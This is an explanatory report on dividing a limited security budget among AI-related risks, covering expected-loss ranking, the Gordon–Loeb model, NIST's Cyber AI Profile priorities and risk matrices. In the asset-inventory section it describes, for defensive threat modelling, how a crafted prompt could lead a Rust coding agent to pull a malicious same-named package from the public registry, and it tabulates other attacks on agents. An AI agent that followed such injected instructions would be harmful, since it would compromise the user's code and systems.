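# Choosing which AI assets and risks to protect when the defence budget is limited

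## What there is to protect and what a limited budget can buy

Allocating a security budget means dividing a fixed sum among protective measures when the sum is too small to pay for all of them. Governments have long faced this problem with airports and bridges, and companies have faced it with their computer networks. The spread of artificial intelligence has made the problem larger because AI systems are themselves worth stealing or sabotaging, and attackers also use AI against other targets.

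Several kinds of defender face this choice. A company that trains AI models has to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run the model) and limit what customers do with the product. A firm that only uses AI has to secure its chatbots and software agents alongside its ordinary networks. A government is responsible for hospitals and power grids that it often doesn't own. A funder, such as a charitable foundation, owns none of the assets and decides only which tools or research to pay for. These defenders count losses differently. If thieves copy a model and use it for fraud, the developer loses revenue and reputation, but the victims' losses don't appear in its accounts. A measure against theft can therefore be worth buying for the government even if it isn't for the developer.

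Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports on a survey by IANS, a research and advisory firm, and Artico Search. It found that yearly security budgets range from about $1m at companies with revenue of $100m or less to more than $30m at companies with revenue above $10bn, and that overall spending rose 5%. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, adds that the median budget in the same survey of 500 US security executives did not grow and that 55% of respondents held theirs flat or cut it, though 69% named AI as a priority for any new money. BCG, a consultancy, found more widespread growth among about 300 security leaders worldwide, more than 80% of whom continue to increase their budgets into 2027. The difference in samples may explain the gap. BCG nevertheless finds that the extra money has to cover more work,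 because the same teams must now defend the old networks, secure AI systems and respond to attackers who use AI.

### Three things money can protect

Spending on AI security can protect the AI system itself (its weights, its training data and the service through which people reach it) with measures such as access controls and encryption. It can also protect the public from users who get harmful help from that system, such as working malware or a plan for a fraud. Measures against this are called misuse safeguards, and they include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Finally, spending can protect outside systems from attackers, whichever AI they use. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its network is safer whether the attacker rents a commercial model, steals one or downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy.

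These categories overlap. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the operator's filters, so money spent on guarding weights also buys some protection from misuse. But one company's filters don't prevent misuse of a rival's model that lacks them.

An official scheme from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the field a little differently. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing cybersecurity risks from AI, uses the headings Secure, Defend and Thwart, which a NIST presentation explains as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI. "Defend" describes a tool, which may protect any of the assets above. All three headings are written from the standpoint of a single organisation, and none names the harm that its customers may do to outsiders with its own model. For a leading AI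 developer, that harm could be the largest loss of all. *AI Security Map* (2025) includes such harm. It lists the properties that AI must have inside an information system, separately lists the harms to individuals and society when someone attacks or misuses the AI, and traces the links between the two lists.

### Drawing up an asset inventory

Before putting prices on anything, a defender needs a list of assets, meaning everything whose theft, misuse or failure would cause loss. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Intel, gives a procedure for making this list for AI systems. It separates objects that are valuable in themselves, such as personal data, from objects that matter only because they protect something else, such as the key that encrypts the data.

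The defender goes through the system stage by stage, from data collection through training to deployment, and notes the assets present in each. Eight types recur:

- inputs
- outputs
- explanations attached to outputs
- datasets
- model parameters, including the weights
- criteria for validation or monitoring
- results of validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings that govern a model's design and training

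For each asset, the defender records what an attacker could do to it, in more detail than "read" and "write". For example, an attacker may be able to add data to a training set without seeing the rest of it, which is enough for some poisoning attacks. For components from outside, such as a downloaded model, the defender records an assumption about how far to trust them and the reason for it. Finally, the defender compares the inventory with a catalogue of known attacks that lists the capabilities each one requires. An attack counts as feasible if the inventory includes all the capabilities it requires.

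Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply this to an agent that writes, compiles and debugs programs in Rust. They list six assets: the model that generates code, a second model that interprets compiler errors, the environment where the agent runs commands, a dataset of how programs behaved when run, the user's project code, and the credentials for Cargo, Rust's package manager. They then examine where the system is open to attack.

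| Part of the agent | What an attacker could do | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Code-generation model | Obtain malicious or flawed code through crafted prompts | Input checks, scans of the output |
| Debugger connection | Read memory beyond the intended scope | Restricted commands, sandbox |
| Package resolution | Slip in a malicious package | Private registry only, checksums |
| Shell commands | Run arbitrary system commands | List of permitted commands, isolated container |
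| File access | Read or change files outside the project | Read-only folders, access audits |

One attack shows why the list has to cover the whole system. The attacker's prompt leads the agent to add an internal company package to the project without naming the private registry that holds it. When the agent builds the program, Cargo looks in the public registry, finds a malicious package the attacker has published there under the same name, and installs it. The attack involves the project code, the command environment and the code-generation model, and it requires knowing how the company has set up its private registry. The defender can stop the attack at any of several points, perhaps most simply with a wrapper that forces Cargo to use the private registry.

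The table has no column for how often an attack will happen or what it will cost. The agent is an illustration, and the paper does not test how many incidents the procedure prevents. An inventory like this makes a defender less likely to overlook an asset, but the defender cannot use it to rank the controls.

### Expected loss and marginal risk reduction

Ranking risks requires a common unit, usually expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event in a given period multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a developer estimates that there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals its model weights, and that the theft would cause $500m in damage. The expected loss is then $10m a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tracks several ways AI can raise expected loss, including by increasing the number of attackers and the number of attempts they make.

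Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, write the value of a protective measure as a product:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses in that attack × reduction in risk

The defender then compares the benefit with the cost. In the example of the stolen weights, a measure that removes 30% of the risk is worth $3m a year.

It matters that the formula multiplies its terms instead of adding them. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system at the US Department of Homeland Security that gave a potential target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target that scores 80 for vulnerability and consequences and 0 for likelihood outranks one that scores 55 and 20, even though nobody will attack the first and its expected loss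 is zero. They also object to purely relative rankings, because ranking New York above Columbus, Ohio, doesn't show that protection is worth its cost in either city.

The probability is usually the least reliable number in the product, so Mueller and Stewart work backwards. They take the $75bn-a-year increase in US government spending on domestic security after the attacks of September 2001, assume that it removed 45% of the risk, and calculate how many attacks would otherwise have to occur each year to justify the spending. They get 1,667 attacks at $100m each, or 167 at $1bn each. The 45% is their own assumption, which they consider generous, and both men openly criticise the spending. A sceptic can substitute another figure, but even 90% would require 833 attacks a year at $100m each. For AI risks with little history behind them, this break-even number is often easier to debate than a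 guessed probability.

Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but the relevant quantity for a budget holder is marginal risk reduction, the fall in expected loss bought by the next unit of money. It tends to shrink as spending grows, since defenders generally take the cheap and effective measures first. Mueller and Stewart compare this to a road authority putting up warning signs at a dangerous bend before it rebuilds the highway.

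*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of a firm that deploys AI, makes the shrinkage exact. Let α be the amount of AI the firm deploys and d its spending on AI-specific defence, and let λθ be the product of two parameters, for the AI's capability and for the size of a breach loss. The next dollar of defence then saves

λθ × α² / (α + d)²

dollars. If λθ is 4, the first dollar saves $4. By the time d equals α the next dollar saves only $1, and the firm should stop. If λθ is 1 or less, even the first dollar fails to return more than it costs, and the best spending on AI-specific defence is nothing. The shape of the curve is an assumption, but the stopping rule is general: spend until the next dollar saves a dollar.

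A fixed budget usually runs out before that point. The best plan is then one in which moving a dollar from one measure to another would not lower the total loss. The size of a risk matters only because it affects how much loss each dollar can prevent. Spending on a huge risk may be poor value because nobody knows how to reduce it cheaply, while spending on a modest risk may be good value because a simple repair removes half of it.

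### Four projects and $10m

Take a defender with $10m and four candidate projects, each of which addresses a different risk. Costs and losses refer to the same period.

| Project | Expected loss | Cost | Share removed | Saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100m | $10m | 8% | $8m | $0.80 |
| B | $40m | $4m | 30% | $12m | $3.00 |
| C | $20m | $3m | 40% | $8m | $2.67 |
| D | $10m | $3m | 50% | $5m | $1.67 |

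Ranking the projects by size of risk puts A first, which uses the whole $10m budget and saves $8m. When they are ranked by saving per dollar, B, C and D come first. Together they cost the same $10m and save $25m, more than three times as much. Project A would be a mistake even for a defender with unlimited funds, because it costs more than it saves. The expected loss it addresses would have to reach $125m for it to break even.

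The better plan spends nothing on the largest risk on the register, and whoever signs it off will have to defend that. One useful response is to check whether the first part of A could be bought on its own, since it may return much more per dollar than A as a whole. If $2m bought a reduction of 6% and the other $8m only the remaining 2%, that first part would save $6m, or $3 per dollar, as good a rate as B's. Buying it together with B and C would bring the total saving to $26m for $9m.

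The sums also depend on the savings not overlapping and on attackers not simply moving on to whatever the defender left unprotected. Overlapping savings can make any priority list go wrong, as Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*

Even ranking by saving per dollar can fail when the defender must buy each project whole. With $6m, a defender who followed the ranking would buy B, save $12m and leave $2m unspent, whereas C and D together cost exactly $6m and save $13m. Mathematicians call choosing the best set of whole items within a limit the knapsack problem. No fixed ranking solves it for every budget, since B is the right choice with $4m but not with $6m.

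*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) models how a firm chooses security controls within a budget. Each control comes in several levels, and the firm picks at most one level of each. The expected damage at each target counts as a separate objective. A defender deciding whether to fund each of four projects can check all sixteen combinations by hand. With thirty projects there are more than a billion combinations, but software can solve many practical cases exactly.

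*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) uses simulations to compare the best possible allocation with those produced by the simple indices in commercial risk software, such as probability times impact. For a given cost, the simple indices sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the attainable risk reduction. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except at the smallest budgets. The knapsack problem explains this exception, because when a budget covers only one or two projects, a single bad fit wastes much of the money. The simulations assumed independent risks and projects that did not interact, so the percentages will not carry over to a real company. Still, the results suggest that leaving out cost is a much larger error than solving the knapsack problem imperfectly.

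Real defenders seldom have a table as complete as the one above. NIST (2026) observes that setting priorities helps an organisation decide what to address first when resources are limited, but that the right order can vary with how it uses AI, its context and its maturity.

Nine cases show different ways of coping with a limited budget: how much a firm spends on security in total; NIST's priority labels; nine quantified cyberattack models; airport patrols and AI audits planned against an attacker who adapts; how to divide money between testing and repairing a deployed AI system; misuse safeguards on a released model; how strongly to protect model weights; the order in which to fix the thousands of software flaws that AI finds; and the national programmes of Britain and Estonia.

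## How much a firm should spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known method for setting a firm's total security budget predates modern AI. It comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a company website. The firm should spend until the next dollar saves only a dollar, and the model calculates that amount.

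### From vulnerability to a budget

The model requires two numbers and a curve:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing beyond its existing protection.
- L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attempts one in the period.
- S(z,v), the breach function, is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent a further z on protection.

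The expected loss is vL before the extra spending and S(z,v)L after it. The net benefit of spending z is therefore

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the one before, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. The net benefit is highest where one more dollar reduces the expected loss, S(z,v)L, by exactly one dollar. If the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the net benefit is highest at zero spending.

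To get actual figures they study two families of breach function:

Class I: S = v / (αz + 1)^β

Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive security spending is.

Suppose a breach would cost $20m and there is a 50% chance that someone attempts one this year, so L is $10m. If v is 0.5, the expected loss is $5m. With the class I function, β = 1 and α = 1 per $1m, the first $1m of spending halves the breach probability. With z in millions, the next dollar saves 5/(z + 1)² dollars. This equals 1 when z + 1 is the square root of 5, so the firm should spend about $1.24m. The remaining expected loss is about $2.24m, and the firm's total cost falls from $5m to about $3.47m.

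If v rises to 0.8, the expected loss rises by 60%, to $8m, but the best budget rises by only 48%, to about $1.83m. In this example, the best budget rises less than proportionately once the expected loss exceeds $4m. At $4m, the best budget is $1m, or 25% of the expected loss, which is the highest share possible for class I with β = 1.

Class II can give very different advice from the same inputs.

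| Vulnerability v | Expected loss | Best spending, class I | Best spending, class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1m | $0 | $0.36m |
| 0.5 | $5m | $1.24m | $1.79m |
| 0.8 | $8m | $1.83m | $2.60m |
| 0.9 | $9m | $2.00m | $0 |

The zero in the last row comes from the shape of the class II function. The first $1m lowers a breach probability of 0.5 to 0.25, but it lowers one of 0.9 only to 0.81, which saves $0.9m, less than the $1m spent. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit, where so many people know about the plan that even mild secrecy may cost too much. They conclude that a firm may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable assets than on the most vulnerable ones.

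### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

For both classes, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. To see where this limit comes from, suppose every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that S = v·e^(−kz) for some constant k. The best budget is then ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL, which peaks at 1/e when x = e. Class II behaves this way for any given v. In class I, each dollar removes a smaller percentage than the one before, and the share stays below the same limit.

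Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), showed that it does not. His counterexample starts from a threat that the firm can remove completely by spending a sum b:

S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 from there on

With an expected loss of $5m again, b at $5m and k just above 2, the best budget is now close to $2.5m, or half the expected loss. Willemson then adjusts the tail of the curve to meet all the original assumptions without moving this optimum. If he also drops the technical requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, the best budget can come arbitrarily close to 100% of the expected loss.

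Kjell Hausken, an economist, had already found exceptions in a different way. One of his functions is a logistic curve, on which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves much more, until returns diminish. This breaks the assumption that returns diminish from the start, so Willemson regards it as a considerable departure from the original model.

Later proofs, including one by the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov, established a condition under which the ceiling holds. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) states that the breach function must be log-convex in z, which means each extra dollar must remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the last one did. Willemson's function doesn't meet this condition because the percentage grows as the firm approaches complete protection. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*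 (2016), Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou accept that the rule can fail when such conditions don't hold.

These exceptions matter in practice because many security measures are all-or-nothing. If a $4m repair would eliminate an expected loss of $5m and half a repair would achieve nothing, the firm should pay the $4m, which is 80% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb rule out such cases by assuming that new security spending has no fixed costs.

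*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless applies the ceiling to controls on AI agents and concludes that a programme costing more than about a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". These controls include systems that record what each agent did and which data it used. Such systems have a large fixed cost, which the proof doesn't account for. A budget above 37% of the expected harm therefore deserves scrutiny, but it isn't necessarily wasteful.

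### Nobody has measured the curve well

A firm can use past incidents to estimate what a breach would cost, but it is much harder to find out how another $1m of security spending would change the probability of a breach. Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura, who studied Japanese firms and viruses spread by email, found that class II fitted their data better than class I. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* calls this evidence "rather remote". Tanaka and Matsuura compared only two families of curves, and they looked at the ratio between breach probabilities at two levels of spending, but several different curves could produce the same ratio. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, describes the model more favourably as "at least partially confirmed" in several settings.

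The effect of this gap in knowledge depends on the kind of error. The earlier firm, with an expected loss of $5m, spends $1.24m because it believes α is 1. If α is actually 0.25 or 4, the firm's total cost is only about $0.1m higher than it would be with the best budget, because total cost changes slowly around that budget.

Choosing the wrong class can cost far more. At a vulnerability of 0.9, a firm that assumes class II spends nothing. If class I is right, the firm bears a total cost of $9m when it could have paid $5m. The opposite mistake, spending $2m when class II is right, costs it only about $0.3m. In this example, a firm that can't tell which class applies should therefore hesitate before using a formula to justify spending nothing on a highly vulnerable asset.

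### Several assets under one budget

Gordon and Loeb treat one asset at a time. A firm with enough money can solve the problem separately for each asset. If the budget is too small to fund all of those solutions, the firm should divide it so that the last dollar spent on each asset it funds saves the same amount.

Suppose the firm has $2m to spend on two assets, both with class I functions and β = 1. The first is the asset from the example above, with an expected loss of $5m and α = 1. The second has a larger expected loss, $8m, but is harder to protect, with α = 0.2. The first dollar spent cuts expected loss by $5 on the easier asset and by $1.60 on the harder one. The firm should put about the first $0.77m into the easier asset, until the saving from another dollar there has also fallen to $1.60, and then divide the rest between the two. In total, about $1.09m goes to the easier asset and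 $0.91m to the harder one, and the last dollar saves about $1.15 on each. This leaves an expected loss of about $9.2m, compared with $10.7m if the firm spent the whole budget on the asset with the larger expected loss.

Huang and Behara (2013), in *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks*, study how a firm allocates a fixed budget against several kinds of attack at once. They derive their breach functions from the theory of scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have a very large number of connections.

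Equalising savings is harder when one purchase protects several assets, or when one control makes another work better. Gordon and Loeb leave out spending that covers several assets with correlated risks. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) points out that their model suits technical controls that work independently. Information about attackers' methods is different because it mainly helps a firm make better use of the controls it already has.

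### Attacks that use AI

In September 2026 Gordon, Loeb and Zhou published a study that applies the model to AI-driven attacks. They still advise that a security budget should generally not exceed 37% of the expected loss, according to *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026). They recommend that firms update their estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending as threats change. They also discuss eight obstacles to good budgeting. For example, nobody sees the savings from attacks that didn't happen, and the finance chief often controls the budget while the security chief is responsible for the results.

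More dangerous attackers don't always justify a larger budget. In the running example, if AI makes an attempted breach certain instead of 50% likely, L doubles to $20m and the best budget rises from $1.24m to $2.16m. If AI instead helps attackers get around defences, so that α falls from 1 to 0.5, the best budget falls slightly from $1.24m to $1.16m because each dollar of protection buys less. The remaining expected loss still rises from $2.24m to $3.16m. If AI tools help the defender and α doubles from 1 to 2, the best budget falls to $1.08m and the remaining expected loss falls to $1.58m.

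Gordon (2025), in *Risk Matters*, observes that AI helps both attackers and defenders, and that firms must also decide how much of their security budget to spend on AI tools. He says the cost of these tools depends on factors such as whether the firm can use existing open-source models and whether it has to hire new staff. *Who Pays?*, from the think tank CSIS, expects organisations that can get access to the most advanced models to suffer fewer breaches. In the Gordon–Loeb model, such access may give one firm a higher α than another, so the two may need different budgets even if their expected losses are the same.

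The original model also assumes that the probability of an attack is fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds that the best budget is larger when attackers invest in wearing down the defences.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new software flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models an organisation that faces about 60 attacks a year, each of which temporarily makes further attacks more likely. The organisation can change its spending at any time, and its protection loses value as technology ages. If a breach costs $10,000 on average, the best spending policy cuts expected losses for the year from about $395,000 to about $142,000.

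This adaptive policy raises the net benefit over the best constant rate of spending by up to 15% for an organisation that starts with little protection, and by 2.6% for one that starts with a lot. Callegaro and colleagues also tested schedules set in advance by a planner who ignores the bursts. If the planner also assumes only 27 attacks a year, the adaptive policy does 7.6 to 11.4% better for an organisation that starts with no protection. If the planner has the average right, the advantage is 0.04 to 0.6%. Most of the gain over constant spending therefore seems to come from varying the spending over the year, and very little from reacting to bursts. The parameters don't come from a real organisation, but the results suggest that a firm should improve its estimate of average attack frequency before paying for a system that adjusts the budget in real time.

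### When a better AI is worth deploying less

Gordon and Loeb treat a firm's vulnerability as given, but a firm that adopts AI partly chooses its own, because every agent with access to company data gives attackers another way in. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, the firm jointly chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it.

With θ for the AI's capability and λ for the size of a breach loss, as before, let μ be the firm's readiness to put AI to productive use. When λθ is greater than 1, each unit of deployed AI calls for √(λθ) − 1 units of defence and still leaves an expected breach loss of √(λθ). After subtracting both from the productive value of AI, the firm should deploy

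θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

units. The paper sets λ at 2 for healthcare because breaches there cost about twice the global average, and it sets μ at 2. If capability then rises from 1 to 2, the productive value of each unit rises by 1 but its security burden rises by 1.17. The firm's best response to the better AI is to cut deployment from 1.17 units to 1.00. Without any risk of a breach it would deploy 4. Deployment starts to grow again only when capability rises above 2, the value of λ.

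A firm may also refuse an upgrade. In the paper, when an upgrade raises capability from 0.5 to 2, the retail and industrial firms adopt the new system, while the financial and healthcare firms keep the old one.

All of this assumes that firms give a more capable AI wider access to data and more authority to act. If a firm limits each system to the access its task requires, a breach does no more damage when the AI improves, and the argument for deploying less no longer holds. The numbers only illustrate the formula, because no existing dataset shows how much authority firms give AI systems as capability grows.

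The argument still affects which defences a firm should buy. Monitoring lowers the chance of a breach, whereas tighter access limits reduce the damage and so make it worthwhile to use more AI. In the healthcare example at a capability of 2, halving λ would raise the best level of deployment from 1.00 to 2.17. A firm that counts only the breach losses avoided when it sets its budget would undervalue tighter access limits.

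### Losses borne by outsiders

The firm in the Gordon–Loeb model counts only its own losses. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warns that harm to others may lead private firms to "rational underinvestment", spending the right amount for themselves but too little for society. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), add outsiders' losses to the model and find that the best budget for society exceeds the firm's own best budget by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders.

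Even within that limit, the gap can be very large. Suppose the firm in the running example bears $5m of expected loss and outsiders bear another $45m, as might happen if thieves used a stolen AI model for fraud. The firm still spends $1.24m, but the best budget for society is about $6.07m, nearly five times as much. Spending and remaining losses together come to $23.6m with the firm's budget and $13.1m with the best budget for society.

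A regulator can close this gap by setting a minimum level of security spending or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on clients. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, examines firms whose clients can't observe how much they spend on security. In the model, these firms spend too little, but either measure leads them to spend the efficient amount, given what clients can see. Liability spares the regulator from working out the right budget for each firm, but it works only if victims can show whose breach harmed them and the firm can afford to pay.

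Limiting the use of AI is a cruder remedy. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* considers a regulator who can restrict deployment but can't set the firm's defence budget. In its healthcare example, the regulator should allow no deployment if outsiders lose one and a half times as much as the firm.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model, because they assume a firm that is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Few people would treat a 1% chance of losing $10bn as equivalent to a sure loss of $100m. Decision-makers who dislike such gambles should spend more than the amount the model gives, and how much more depends on how strongly they dislike them.

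## Ranking by priority labels: the NIST Cyber AI Profile

An organisation that lacks the numbers the Gordon–Loeb model requires can start from NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a list on which experts have marked what matters most.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. The framework lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as managing the credentials of every user and device. It groups them under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft profile gives each outcome three priorities, one for each of its focus areas. Secure covers an organisation's own AI systems, with their data and suppliers. Defend covers the use of AI in security work, such as sifting through alerts.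 Thwart covers resilience against attackers who use AI, for example to disguise malware.

A priority of 1 ("high") marks the outcomes most critical to a focus area, which an organisation should typically address first with the resources it has. Outcomes with a 2 ("moderate") come next. A 3 ("foundational") marks outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent, and Megas and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean low priority. They call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise" that draws on expertise and observations in the field. The priorities also don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, so they don't show how much an organisation would save per dollar spent.

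### Three outcomes with different priorities

All three of these outcomes come from the "govern" part of the draft.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation understands and manages its legal, regulatory and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| It understands and communicates which services and capabilities it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It sets and maintains statements of how much risk it will accept | 2 | 2 | 1 |

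Legal duties have a priority of 1 under Defend partly because AI can help with compliance, by summarising requirements or by finding and correcting violations in real time. Defensive AI tools also handle logs and sensitive data, which creates privacy obligations. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues note only that the law on AI is still developing. Under Thwart, they write that standard cybersecurity practices apply, the phrase they use when they have found nothing specific to AI.

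Dependencies get a 1 under Secure because staff need to know which business results rely on AI, how to recognise its mistakes and what to do about them. The advice under Defend is similar but concerns security tools. An organisation should know which of its defences rely on AI and use human checks and confidence thresholds to guard against manipulation and error. Thwart again has only the standard phrase.

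Under both Secure and Defend, the NIST Cyber AI Profile advises that statements of acceptable risk should include risks specific to AI and be updated regularly. It gives these statements a higher priority under Thwart because new AI-enabled attacks may require new recommendations on how much risk to tolerate.

These reasons explain why an outcome is relevant to a focus area, but not why it gets a 1 rather than a 2. At least one rating has no reason. Understanding stakeholders' needs gets a 2 under Thwart, and the only text beside it is the standard phrase.

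In the table, each of the three outcomes gets a 1 in exactly one focus area, so an organisation that can afford to work on only one outcome must first decide which area matters most. The draft has no rule for that. The labels also don't fully rank the outcomes within an area, because 106 outcomes share three labels and at least 36 must have the same one.

### NIST's proposal to drop the priorities

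Megas and colleagues published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST also held a workshop in January. According to NIST, participants supported the profile and asked for practical examples, but didn't want guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them useless. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) also lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes.

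NIST analysed the feedback, which included more than 1,400 comments. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, reports that people found the priority scheme unclear. They wanted better definitions, different names for the levels, another level and an explanation of how NIST had chosen the priorities. They also asked what it meant for one outcome to have different priorities in different focus areas.

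NIST proposed four options. Its slides for the session, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), apply each one to the same outcome, managing identities and credentials.

| Option | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep three levels and define them better | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Add a level for work that should come before everything else | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rate how far AI changes the usual security practice | Minimal | Significant | Substantial |
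| Remove the priorities and keep the explanations | none | none | none |

The explanations are the same under every option. AI systems may need their own credentials so that an organisation can trace what they do (Secure). AI can spot unusual logins that older rules miss, and defensive agents need identities too (Defend). AI also makes it easier for attackers to get credentials (Thwart).

The slides show how easily priority labels can confuse readers. In the four-level version, 4 marks the most urgent work, but 1 ranks above 2. Another version rates how much AI changes the usual practice. It rates Thwart "substantial", although its explanation begins with the statement that standard practices apply, and Secure "minimal", although AI creates a new kind of account to manage there. These ratings are only illustrations, but they would mislead a reader who saw them without the text.

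NIST prefers to remove the priorities. A hospital and a shop use AI differently and follow different regulations, and an organisation that combines this profile with another NIST profile could end up with two conflicting sets of priorities. AI also changes so quickly that the priorities might soon be out of date. Two earlier NIST technology profiles, one for satellite networks and one for positioning and timing services, have no priorities either.

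Another of NIST's reasons is that organisations may use the profile to justify requests for money, and a security chief whose most important project has the lowest label could find it harder to get funding. NIST also points out that readers can't tell whether a priority under Defend reflects a danger or an opportunity to use AI. For example, the explanation for the 1 given to legal duties includes both.

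NIST has not yet replaced the draft. It had planned to release the next version in 2026, but in mid-November its project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer version. The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, with SI standing for "super intelligence". The December 2025 draft is therefore still the only published text and includes the priorities, whose removal is still a proposal.

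### Cox's case against risk matrices

NIST's experts chose their priorities by judgement. Many organisations produce similar labels with a risk matrix, a grid of probability against loss in which each cell has a label such as "low" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that these grids can put risks in the wrong order.

A two-by-two risk matrix might divide probability at 0.5 and loss at $50m. A risk above both cut-offs is high, a risk below both is low, and any other risk is medium.

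| Risk | Probability | Loss | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent fraud | 0.9 | $45m | Medium | $40.5m |
| Theft of a model | 0.51 | $51m | High | $26.0m |

An organisation that follows the labels deals with the theft first, although the fraud's expected loss is more than 50% larger. The matrix ignores how far a risk lies from a cut-off, so the theft ranks higher for barely exceeding both cut-offs, and the fraud's near-certainty does not raise its rank. The error can be much larger when losses have no upper limit. For example, a 40% chance of losing $1bn is also "medium", although its expected loss is $400m.

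This matrix correctly ranks every high risk above every low risk, because any high risk has an expected loss of at least $25m and any low risk has less than that. Cox treats this as a minimum requirement for a usable matrix. The errors all involve the medium cells.

Those errors can be systematic. In security, common attacks often do little damage and the worst attacks are rare. Cox shows that when probability falls as loss rises, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Suppose that every risk an organisation faces lies on a straight line on which probability falls by 0.1 for each additional $10m of loss:

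| Probability | Loss | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $15m | Medium | $9.0m |
| 0.4 | $35m | Low | $14.0m |
| 0.1 | $65m | Medium | $6.5m |

On this line, every low risk has a larger expected loss than every medium one. An organisation that used the matrix to choose between a low and a medium risk would therefore always choose wrongly, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

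A finer grid reduces these errors but can't remove them. A risk with half the probability needs twice the loss to have the same expected loss, so risks with equal expected loss lie on a curve, which rectangular cells can only approximate. Cox found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. The inputs are also open to interpretation. If an attack might cost $5m or $200m, two careful assessors can put it in different columns.

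NIST's priorities don't come from a matrix, so the arithmetic of cut-offs doesn't apply to them directly. But they are coarse, like the ratings in a matrix, and they have no definite cut-offs that an outsider could use to check them.

### Savings that overlap

In a ranking, each project's place depends only on its own merits, but its value can depend on what else the defender buys. More accurate labels would not solve this problem, which Cox describes in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*

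Suppose three projects cost the same and there is money for two. Project A gives staff physical security keys, so that a stolen password is useless, and saves $10m. Project B filters out the phishing emails that attackers use to steal passwords, and saves $9m. Project C adds offline backups and saves $6m. A and B stop the same attack, so together they save only $11m.

| Purchase | Total saving |
|---|---|
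| A and B, the top two in the ranking | $11m |
| B and C | $15m |
| A and C | $16m |

The ranking is correct for a defender who can buy only one project. It is wrong for the second purchase because B adds only $1m once A is in place. In this case, the defender can avoid the mistake by buying A and then re-ranking the remaining projects by what each would add.

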